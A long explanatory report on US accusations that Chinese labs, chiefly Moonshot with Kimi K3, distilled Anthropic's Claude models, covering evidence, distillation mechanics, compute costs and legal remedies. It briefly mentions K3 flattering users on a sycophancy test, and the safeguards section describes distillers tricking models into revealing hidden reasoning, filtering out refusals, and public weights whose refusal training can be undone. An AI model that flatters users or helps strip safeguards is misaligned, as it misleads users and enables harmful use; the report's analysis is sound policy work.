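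In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood (2026) said that other American companies, including Google and xAI, had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models in breach of their terms. He also pointed to a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. "External data" could include text that DeepSeek had every right to use, so this is far from an admission.

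### Did Moonshot distil Fable to build Kimi K3?

On 22 July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to train K3. This was more specific than anything Anthropic had alleged against Moonshot in February, because it identified both models. According to Asia Times, Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models on a large scale, which let it switch between access methods to avoid detection. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

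Kratsios did not say where the information came from. It would strongly support Anthropic's complaints about Moonshot if American intelligence agencies obtained it separately, but if it came from Anthropic's own logs, the government was repeating an interested party's complaint. Anthropic's logs are a realistic source, because Anthropic was already passing its findings to the authorities, and in April the White House had told agencies to share information on distillation with AI companies.

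Bessent cited a different kind of evidence, telling Fox Business, "We are finding watermarks of our US large language models" on many Chinese models. A language model's watermark is usually a faint statistical pattern that the provider adds to the model's output so that it can recognise the text later. Finding that pattern in another model's output would be hard to explain unless that model had been trained on the watermarked text. But Bessent did not say whose watermark officials had found, how they had tested for it, or whether K3 was one of the models. He may have used the word loosely to mean any trace of an American model's style.

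#### The problem of timing

Moonshot's defenders had a good argument based on timing, because Fable had been available only briefly before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Fable is a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with extra safeguards against hacking, and it first became public in June, according to Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted both models, fearing that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere might use them, and Anthropic disabled them worldwide. Access to Fable returned around 1 July.

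Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the accusation on X, writing, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Xian is right that nobody could have trained K3 from scratch on Fable's outputs in two weeks. Developers first train such a model for a long time on an enormous body of text (pre-training), and K3's pre-training text reportedly runs only to early 2026, months before Fable came out.

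But Kratsios had not said that Moonshot trained the whole model that way. After pre-training, a developer refines the model on a much smaller set of examples and exercises (post-training), which could include a rival's answers. At the daily rate Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, a company could collect about 4.5 million exchanges in a week, more than Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot's whole earlier campaign. Xian also left out the short period in June when Fable was available. Moonshot would still have needed time to train on the answers and test the result before the launch, so the schedule was tight but not impossible.

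The timing therefore limits how much Fable can have contributed to K3. It is much weaker evidence against distillation from older Claude models, which Moonshot had months to query. Kratsios's claim about Fable is harder to defend than a general claim that Moonshot used Claude's outputs to train K3.

#### Traces of Claude in K3

Anyone can look for signs of Claude in K3's behaviour. K3 calls itself Claude about 15% of the time, according to the personal blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026). If the figure is right, Moonshot's training data contained text written by Claude. But people have posted many of Claude's replies online, and a model can pick up the name from those. The name also doesn't show which version of Claude wrote the text or how Moonshot obtained it.

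Users noticed subtler resemblances. Danielle Fong wrote that K3 had absorbed much of what made Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both difficult and smart. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quoted her in *On Kimi K3* and wondered whether distillation also explained why K3 flattered users almost as much as Claude did on a test of flattery. These are impressions, but Fong's would fit distillation from the older Opus models at least as well as distillation from Fable.

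The Decoder noted that K3 lagged well behind frontier models in cyber and mathematical skills, and suggested that both gaps could also be signs of distillation. Distillation could plausibly explain the cyber gap, because Fable refuses many hacking tasks and a model trained on its replies would have few good examples to learn from. Mowshowitz found this explanation interesting, but some of the users he quoted offered others: Moonshot might have deliberately left such material out of the training data, or K3 might simply be poor at complex reasoning. Refusals would not explain the gap in mathematics, since Fable has no reason to refuse mathematical tasks.

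According to third-party notes on K3's technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples, then trained nine specialist versions of it by trial and error and distilled them into a single model. This kind of distillation is accepted practice. If Claude's answers did enter K3's post-training, they were most likely among the examples used in the first step. The public cannot check this from the published weights, which reveal the model's design but not where its training data came from.

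#### Experts who doubted that distillation explains K3

Several experts thought Washington was overstating the role of distillation. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration before joining OpenAI, wrote soon after the launch, "I don't think its performance can be explained away by distillation". His judgment is more persuasive because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and had accused a Chinese company of distillation.

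Lambert reached a similar view in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026), writing that distillation from closed American models had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", if at all. He thought Moonshot had succeeded through data, algorithms and model design, as the leading American companies had. Lambert had met some of the Kimi team in China and admired its culture, so he was not a detached observer. He and Ball both wrote before Kratsios's accusation, so they were judging the model's performance, not the government's evidence.

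Mowshowitz took a position between them and the White House. He thought distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, was "clearly part of the story" but "nothing close to the whole story". He attributed many of K3's gains to its record size. A preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, put K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If Fable had given Moonshot an extraordinary boost, K3 should have scored above that trend. But earlier Chinese models may also have benefited from distillation, so the trend may already include some of its effect.

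Mowshowitz also cited an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind the frontier. He thought its post-training was closer, partly because of distillation. This is roughly what one would expect if Moonshot had built its own base model and then refined it with some help from Claude, but also if Moonshot were simply better at post-training than at pre-training.

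Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia systems, probably for training. If that is true, Moonshot had more computing power than the export controls were meant to allow, which slightly weakens the case that distillation from Claude is the main explanation for how it built K3.

### The Chinese replies

Moonshot had denied the charge before Kratsios made it. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, its head of business, said the company had not built K3 by distilling other AI models and credited three innovations of its own, according to Asia Times. He said one doubled training efficiency, another let the model handle ten times as much text at once, and a third made its reasoning 25% faster. Engineers could study some of these innovations once Moonshot published the weights, but they had only Huang's denial and Kratsios's accusation to judge whether Moonshot had used a rival's answers.

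China's Ministry of Commerce answered the accusation about K3 on 27 July, the day of Amodei's post, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The Georgetown University research centre that translated the statement described it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation. The spokesperson said the American charges lacked "any actual evidence", had no legal basis and amounted to a double standard. The ministry threatened to take "all measures necessary" to defend China's interests.

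The ministry's complaint about evidence was fair, judging by the public record, since neither Kratsios nor Bessent had published any. Its other arguments were weaker. Like Xian, the spokesperson pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases, which is evidence against heavy use of Fable but not against the use of earlier models. The spokesperson also argued that some Chinese models already led the world, but a model can surpass the one it was distilled from. Lambert gave the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

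The ministry had a stronger case on double standards. It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. At least one, Thinking Machines Lab, had done so openly. The company, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, said in July that it had started post-training its first model, Inkling, with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A commentary on the Chinese site Guancha, quoted by Asia Times, complained that Americans who did this were praised as engineers while the Chinese were branded thieves.

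Thinking Machines, a U.S. company, also distilled a Chinese model, Moonshot's K2.5, for Inkling. But it disclosed what it had done, and Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use. Anthropic, by contrast, alleges the secret use of a closed model.

Critics in the United States pointed to a different double standard. Lichtenberg reported that when Anthropic made its February accusations, many commentators recalled that the company had itself trained on other people's work without asking. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. That history makes Anthropic's indignation harder to sympathise with, but it is irrelevant to whether the four companies did what Anthropic says.

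## How does copying by distillation work, and how much does it gain?

Training a model on a rival's answers is cheap, but the company still has to build a base model first and improve the copy afterwards. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that a distiller can get close to a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. That is a large advantage, but it would not make up for the tenfold shortage of computing power that many Chinese companies face.

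### From questions to a trained student

The distiller starts by choosing tasks, which is often the hardest part. A typical set has about a million prompts, according to Lambert (2026, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). He thinks copying helps most when a company enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics test on which American models are far ahead. A company that wanted to catch up would gather similar problems and have a frontier model solve them.

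Next, the distiller collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. Lambert considers answers without reasoning very hard to train on. Many American developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning. Distillers try to trick a model into revealing it or, as DeepSeek allegedly did, have the model reconstruct the steps afterwards.

The distiller then filters the results. It can run code against tests, compare mathematical answers with known solutions, and delete duplicates and refusals. It can also use the teacher to look for subtle errors in other training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts this use as a separate method of distillation.

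Finally, the distiller fine-tunes its own model on what remains. The result is hard to predict, so access to Claude doesn't guarantee a good copy of it. Lambert wrote in February that researchers had seen many cases in which a teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse. Two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, also struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often worked best.

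### What the student is trained to match

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities are from a target, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss.

In the classic form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the target is the teacher's whole set of probabilities. At each position in the text:

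classic loss = −Σ T(v) × log S(v)

Here T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%. The student learns from this one example both the right answer and which wrong answers are plausible.

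A customer who asks the same question through an API usually sees only the word "Canberra". The distiller then has to use the loss that developers use in ordinary pre-training:

next-token loss = −log S(w)

Here w is the token the teacher wrote. The loss is 0.69 if the student gave Canberra a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. The student learns nothing about Sydney or Melbourne from this example.

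Over many unfiltered samples, the two losses have the same average, because the teacher writes each token as often as its probability implies. But the second method needs more examples, since the distiller would have to ask about Australia roughly 50 times to see "Melbourne" once. Mistral could use the classic method for its small models because it owned the teacher. A company that distils Claude cannot, because an API does not reveal the necessary probabilities, as Lambert explained. Even if it did, models from different companies often divide text into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare.

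The next-token loss also rewards the student for copying the teacher's turns of phrase. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models call themselves Claude.

### The teacher as examiner and task-writer

After fine-tuning, developers improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At this stage, the model has to learn from its own attempts. Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra trains its own models, wrote in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that adding another model's answers during reinforcement learning does harm.

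A teacher can still help by grading. A simple program can check a sum, but CNAS points out that it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has converted a large codebase to another programming language without breaking anything. The distiller can send the student's attempts and a marking scheme to the teacher, then use the scores as the reward.

Lambert doubts that Chinese companies gain much this way. Models are unreliable graders, and he thinks a company could not afford to use one as expensive as Fable to grade the huge number of attempts in a large training run. He suggests that DeepSeek used its alleged grading queries to Claude only for a small experiment or to start training a grader of its own.

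The teacher can also write the tasks. According to Anthropic, some distillers want tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. A coding task might consist of a program with a hidden bug and a test that passes only once the bug is fixed. The distiller's model can then practise on these tasks indefinitely without another query to Claude. Counting queries may therefore understate the gain, because Lambert says that good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed practice environments, are now often harder to get than answers.

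### How much computing power does the copying take?

Anthropic's largest accusation up to July, the 28.8 million exchanges it attributed to Alibaba's operators, can serve as an example. The calculation rests on four assumptions, none of which comes from Anthropic or Alibaba:

- Each exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, or 57.6 billion tokens in total.
- The student uses 32 billion parameters to process each token. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.)
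- Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, a common rule of thumb.
- The student goes through the text once.

Training on the copied answers would then take 6 × 32 billion × 57.6 billion operations, or about 1.1 × 10²². Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁴, roughly 260 times as many. The second figure is realistic for a Chinese frontier model, since Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2 Thinking and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5.

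The computing power needed for copying depends heavily on the length of each exchange. If exchanges run to 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, pre-training would take only about 20 to 50 times as much computing power as the copying. At 2,000 tokens each, the answers would be fairly cheap to buy. Prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) imply that output from Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20 per million tokens in October. At that rate, the answers' 57.6 billion tokens would cost about $1.2 million.

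But a distiller does not save a factor of 260, because copied answers are of little use without a base model already trained on language and code. The student's developer also has to pay to pre-train that model, and the copying adds less than half a percent to the cost. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning, failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI found that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), spent much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models.

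It also leaves out the computing power that the teacher's developer used to write the answers. Lambert thinks the benefit of using that computing power matters most to a company that has money but cannot buy enough chips.

Amodei's premise that distillation needs much less computing power is true of the copying stage. But his argument is about the quality of the finished model, so it depends on how much more computing power a company would need to build an equally good model without a teacher model.

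### What students gain in experiments

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its R1 reasoning model, contains the best-known comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, a figure given in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

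The distilled version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, while the other scored 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek's researchers concluded that distillation was an economical way to improve small models, but that further advances at the frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

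Other researchers have since done better with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several models built on the same Qwen base. One trained with DAPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method, averaged 93.6% on reasoning tests, ahead of DeepSeek's distilled model at 91.4%. Another reinforcement-learning model scored 85.1%, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. A company with excellent methods may therefore do as well without a teacher, but distillation more reliably gives a less expert company a good result.

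DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, and Epoch AI collected their scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
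| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion parameters kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only about 70% on the two harder tests. A company that advertised only the MATH result would make its copy look much better than it was. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that, according to the models' own documentation, DeepSeek fine-tuned these students on samples of text, as a company with API access would. Epoch AI writes instead that DeepSeek trained them on R1's full probabilities, which would make them a poor guide to copying through an API.

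Reasoning traces can make a large difference. In a smaller experiment, Jiang (2026, *DistillGuard*) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on a 14-billion-parameter model's answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation, including the reasoning. The student scored 67.8% on 500 mathematics problems. An otherwise identical student trained only on the final answers scored 31.4%. Part of the drop may have come from teaching the second student to answer without working through the problem. The programming scores did not fall, perhaps because finished code already contains most of what a student needs to learn.

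Single tests like these give very different estimates of how much computing power distillation saves. Using models distilled from R1, Epoch AI estimated a several-fold saving in pre-training on GPQA and a more than hundredfold saving on MATH. To estimate the saving across broad abilities, it looked at two other cases. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled version of GPT-5, probably has several times fewer parameters, yet people who compared the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini does worse on some other tests, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI calls this evidence "patchy", and its estimate of a several-fold saving is an informed guess.

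### Can a student pass its teacher?

Both losses reward the student for behaving exactly like the teacher. But a distiller can train a student that outperforms the teacher by choosing which outputs it imitates. If the teacher solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the distiller can keep only those six, so that the student trains only on successful attempts. The distiller can also combine the strengths of several teachers, or use reinforcement learning to improve on all of them.

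Millidge thinks most of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning. He thinks distilled answers help a model start on problems it could not otherwise solve at all, but that it can also start by sampling many of its own answers and training on the best. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model could learn to reason without any examples. Its R1-Zero learned by trial and error alone, although its answers were harder to read and mixed languages. Lambert agrees that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning.

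Both men know the methods well, but neither is neutral. Lambert builds open models, and Millidge says that Zyphra prefers distilling from models to paying human experts. CNAS, which wants stronger action against China, draws the opposite conclusion from the size of the alleged campaigns. It argues that running such campaigns in so competitive a market would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not helping the companies.

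That argument shows only that distillation is worth its price, which is low. American companies pay experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts to do the same, but Millidge thinks they copy models mainly because it is much cheaper. CNAS replies, in effect, that China's industry for such data is underdeveloped, so Chinese companies probably depend on American models for it. A successful crackdown would mostly raise Chinese companies' costs if Millidge is right, but would also slow them down if CNAS is right, at least until China's data industry grew.

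### How far behind is China?

Recent measurements put China about where Amodei said distillation could bring it, within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. He counted the days since a closed model had first matched Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model appeared. The gap would be wider if American companies already had stronger unreleased models.

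Other measures show larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that on 16 October the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some developers evidently prepare their models for the public tests. A headline on Hacker News cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

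On at least one index, however, a Chinese model came close to leading. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro outscored the original Fable 5, which the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling to build the earlier K3. Even if the accusation is true, Moonshot surpassed the model it allegedly distilled within months, although Anthropic had released better models by then.

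A company that relies on copying is likely to stay behind the developer it copies. It can query a model only after the developer releases it, and then needs time to collect answers and train. Meanwhile the developer is working on its next model and may keep its best one private. But this reasoning applies only to the copied part of a model, so a company that uses distillation could still take the lead through its own research if it has enough computing power.

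The size of the gap also doesn't show what caused it. Amazon can buy American chips freely, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in December, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. Talent, published research, spending and access to chips all affect the gap, and companies with different mixtures of them could end up equally far behind.

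To measure the effect of distillation directly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied answers and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the necessary models and data. Chinese models do relatively well in coding and science and worse on abstract puzzles, but this pattern is not conclusive evidence of distillation, because it could also come from a decision to spend scarce computing power on commercially useful skills.

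Moonshot's gap to the frontier at release shrank from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the two models share a base and differ mainly in their later training. Moonshot credits much more reinforcement learning for the improvement. This supports the view that distillation is becoming less important, but the later training could also have included more of Claude's answers.

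### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's argument that distilled models lose their teacher's safeguards is plausible, because some of those safeguards are outside the model. The company runs separate programs that look for dangerous requests, and it bans customers who make them. A distiller receives only the model's answers, so it copies none of these safeguards.

The original model's training to refuse harmful requests could carry over to the student model, but only if the distiller's data includes examples of refusals. A company that asks Claude millions of programming questions will collect few refusals, and will probably delete those as useless. The student then learns to program but doesn't learn to refuse harmful requests. It may see few examples of hacking, but a model that programs well can apply some of that ability to hacking.

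Tests of recent Chinese models have found weak safeguards. In August, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported similar results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but it usually complied when asked again.

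These results do not show that distillation was the cause. Neither group compared a distilled model with a similar one built independently, and Z.ai was not among the four companies Anthropic had accused by July. A developer that trains a model from scratch without safeguards creates the same danger.

A distiller can also add safeguards if it wants them. The method DeepSeek allegedly used to collect politically safe replies from Claude would also work for questions about viruses. Maier reported that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of security flaws) and reduced it before publishing the weights.

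Once a model's weights are public, though, anyone with the right skills can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests, whether or not its developer used distillation. The British institute therefore treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In July it estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If distillation helps Chinese companies catch up, defenders have less time to prepare.

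## Is distilling a rival's model illegal today?

Distilling a rival's model is probably not illegal in itself, at least in the United States. A customer who trains a competing model on Claude's answers breaks a contract with Anthropic, but courts may refuse to enforce that part of the contract. The methods Anthropic attributes to the Chinese companies, such as opening accounts under false identities, are more likely to be illegal. No court appears to have ruled on either question by early December 2026.

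*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that existing law applies much more easily to obtaining a rival model's answers by deception than to training on them. Public debate often merges these two acts, but either can happen without the other. An American start-up might buy access to Claude under its own name and train a competing model on the answers. A programmer in China, which Anthropic does not serve, might use a false account and never train a model.

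### Breach of contract

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The ban includes training "competing AI models" without Anthropic's approval, and customers may not "support any third party's attempt" to do so. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover ordinary Claude subscriptions, are stricter because they count it as competing to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Under a literal reading, a university researcher could train a small spam filter on answers from the API, but not on answers from a personal subscription. Neither clause makes an exception for academics or American companies.

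Under OpenAI's March 2023 terms, customers could not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), a legal study of such clauses, quotes this wording. OpenAI has since revised its terms, but a later legal analysis, Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, also describes a restriction on the use of outputs.

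To win a contract case, Anthropic would have to prove that the defendant agreed to its terms and broke them, and that the clause is enforceable. Agreement is easy to show for anyone who opened an account, because new users must accept the terms. A breach is also likely, according to *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, an analysis by Hulse, Newby and colleagues for the law firm Fenwick.

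But a contract binds only the people who made it. If a customer posts a million of Claude's answers online, a stranger who trains a model on them has no contract with Anthropic. A laboratory that buys answers from a proxy reseller may be in the same position, although the reseller has broken Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could accuse the laboratory of inducing the breach, but Henderson and Lemley expect most such claims to fail too.

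Enforceability is the harder problem, because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that would create a substitute for copyright. The closest precedent Henderson and Lemley cite is a lawsuit by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics, but it sued Google for copying the transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because Genius was using a contract to control copying. AI companies that do not own their models' answers would be making a similar claim if they sued a rival for breaching their terms by copying those answers.

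Other courts follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, which held that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Under Anthropic's terms, California law applies to most customers outside Europe, and California law is unsettled on this question. In 2024 a federal judge in California stopped the social network X from using its terms against Bright Data, a company that had scraped and sold users' posts. The judge objected that X was trying to create a "private copyright system". Anthropic could reply that Bright Data collected public posts, whereas everyone who queries Claude directly has accepted Anthropic's terms.

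Henderson and Lemley add that California is hostile to agreements not to compete, although its courts treat restraints between businesses more leniently than those on employees. They also believe that bans on competing models *should* fail, because AI companies train on other people's work and then try to stop others from doing the same. That view may have influenced their forecast, but they accept that some courts might enforce the bans.

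Even if Anthropic won, it might recover little money. The commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A distiller who had bought $1.2 million worth of answers, the earlier estimate for a campaign the size of Alibaba's, would owe at most about that much. The consumer terms limit only Anthropic's liability, so they would not protect a distiller who used subscriptions.

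Anthropic can also ask a court to order a customer to stop. Its quickest remedy is to suspend the account, which it can do without going to court.

### Fraud and false identities

For a civil fraud claim, Anthropic would have to prove that someone knowingly lied to obtain access, that it reasonably relied on the lie, and that it suffered a loss as a result. The alleged campaigns fit the first two requirements well. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so a false name or location hides the fact that would have made it refuse. Copyright preemption is also less of a threat to this claim, because fraud requires a lie and not just copying.

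The loss is harder to prove if the distiller paid the full price. Anthropic's real complaint is that it now faces a stronger competitor, and it would have to show how much of that strength came from its model's answers. If it succeeded, a court could award punitive damages. The contract's limit on damages might also not apply, since California law generally does not let people use a contract to escape liability for their own fraud.

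Prosecutors could also consider wire fraud, a federal crime that covers schemes to obtain money or property through false statements sent electronically. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to bring about a transaction can be convicted even without intending to cause a financial loss. This would help prosecutors pursue a distiller who paid in full, but they would still have to persuade a court that Claude's answers, or the computing service that produces them, count as property. A case involving stolen payment cards would be much simpler, because using one is a crime whatever the buyer does with the answers.

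If a reseller lied to open the accounts, prosecutors would also have to show that the laboratory took part in the scheme.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to people who enter a computer system without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Violations carry criminal penalties, and a victim with large enough losses can sue for damages and a court order. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a system does not violate the Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A start-up that gets access under its own name and uses it to train a competing model therefore does not violate the Act merely by breaking its contract.

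A customer who returns after a ban is in a weaker legal position. Sokhansanj thinks that using false accounts or proxies to get around the ban could violate the Act. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

The comparison is imperfect, because many distillers open new accounts instead of using someone else's. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers is a barrier to entry, like a password, or just a contract term. Anthropic would have its strongest case against a company that came back under another name after being expressly banned.

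### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers stronger remedies than contract law, including court orders and up to double damages for deliberate theft. Anthropic would have to prove that it had valuable information, that it took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and that the distiller acquired it by improper means. The Act counts misrepresentation as improper, so evidence of false accounts would help Anthropic meet the last requirement. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a product works by studying it, does not count as improper.

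Anthropic would find it much harder to identify the secret. Claude's weights are secret, but a distiller sees only Claude's answers, which Anthropic sells to anyone with an account. Anthropic's commercial terms even classify those answers as the customer's confidential information.

The best reply is that the secret is everything the model has learned, taken as a whole. On this theory, which Mondaq describes, Anthropic spent billions of dollars on that knowledge and chose to give only controlled access to it. Millions of answers might reveal much of it, even though each reveals very little.

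The theory has some support from *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anyone could look up individually. Sokhansanj replies that Compulife already had a private database, and that the case also involved copied software code. The database matters because scraping enough quotes can reproduce it, whereas training a student model to imitate Claude doesn't recover Claude's weights.

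Anthropic would have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces, since it deliberately withholds them. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full traces. Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's traces, but that does not show it succeeded. If Moonshot had Claude write a new explanation for a finished answer, it did not take an existing secret.

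The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler told the *New York Times* that courts have not explicitly decided whether the 2016 Act covers distillation, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), a study of AI tools that take software apart, finds that trade secret law prohibits reverse engineering only when it involves some other legal violation. This suggests that querying a model on a large scale would not by itself break trade secret law.

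European law may give contracts more weight. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* notes that the EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products but lets a contract restrict it. It also casts doubt on whether answers available to thousands of users can be secret.

### Copyright

Copyright would be Anthropic's most powerful legal claim if it applied, because it binds everyone, including people who never accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic would have to show that it owns a copyright in Claude's answers and that the distiller copied protected expression. Anthropic would probably fail on ownership, because the US Copyright Office recognises only human authors. A user who writes a very creative prompt might own part of the result, but the AI company would not.

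AI companies also give users whatever rights they might have in a model's output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms assigned to the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. Anthropic makes a similar assignment, but only if the customer obeys its terms. It could therefore argue that a distiller who broke those terms never received the rights, but this would not help if Anthropic had no rights in the output to begin with.

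A distiller also does not copy the teacher model's software or weights. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing law. Patents do not protect the teacher model either. Sokhansanj points out that training on a model's answers does not copy a patented method, and that the leading laboratories have not claimed it does.

### Export controls

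To prove an export violation, the government would have to show that someone sent a controlled item or technology abroad, or gave a foreign recipient access to it, without a required licence. An ordinary answer from Claude does not fit that description. Kevin Wolf, who formerly ran export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov, "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model."

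A Biden-era framework would have restricted Chinese access to model weights and to cloud computing for AI, but the Trump administration rescinded it days before it was due to take effect. Even if the framework had taken effect, its control on weights might not have covered a model's answers.

The Commerce Department evidently has some power over access to models, since it restricted Fable and Mythos in June. But its concern was who could use those models, not what customers did with the answers. Treating answers as exports raises another problem, because Anthropic would be the exporter. Penalties might then fall on Anthropic as well as on the people who deceived it.

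### Why there is no test case

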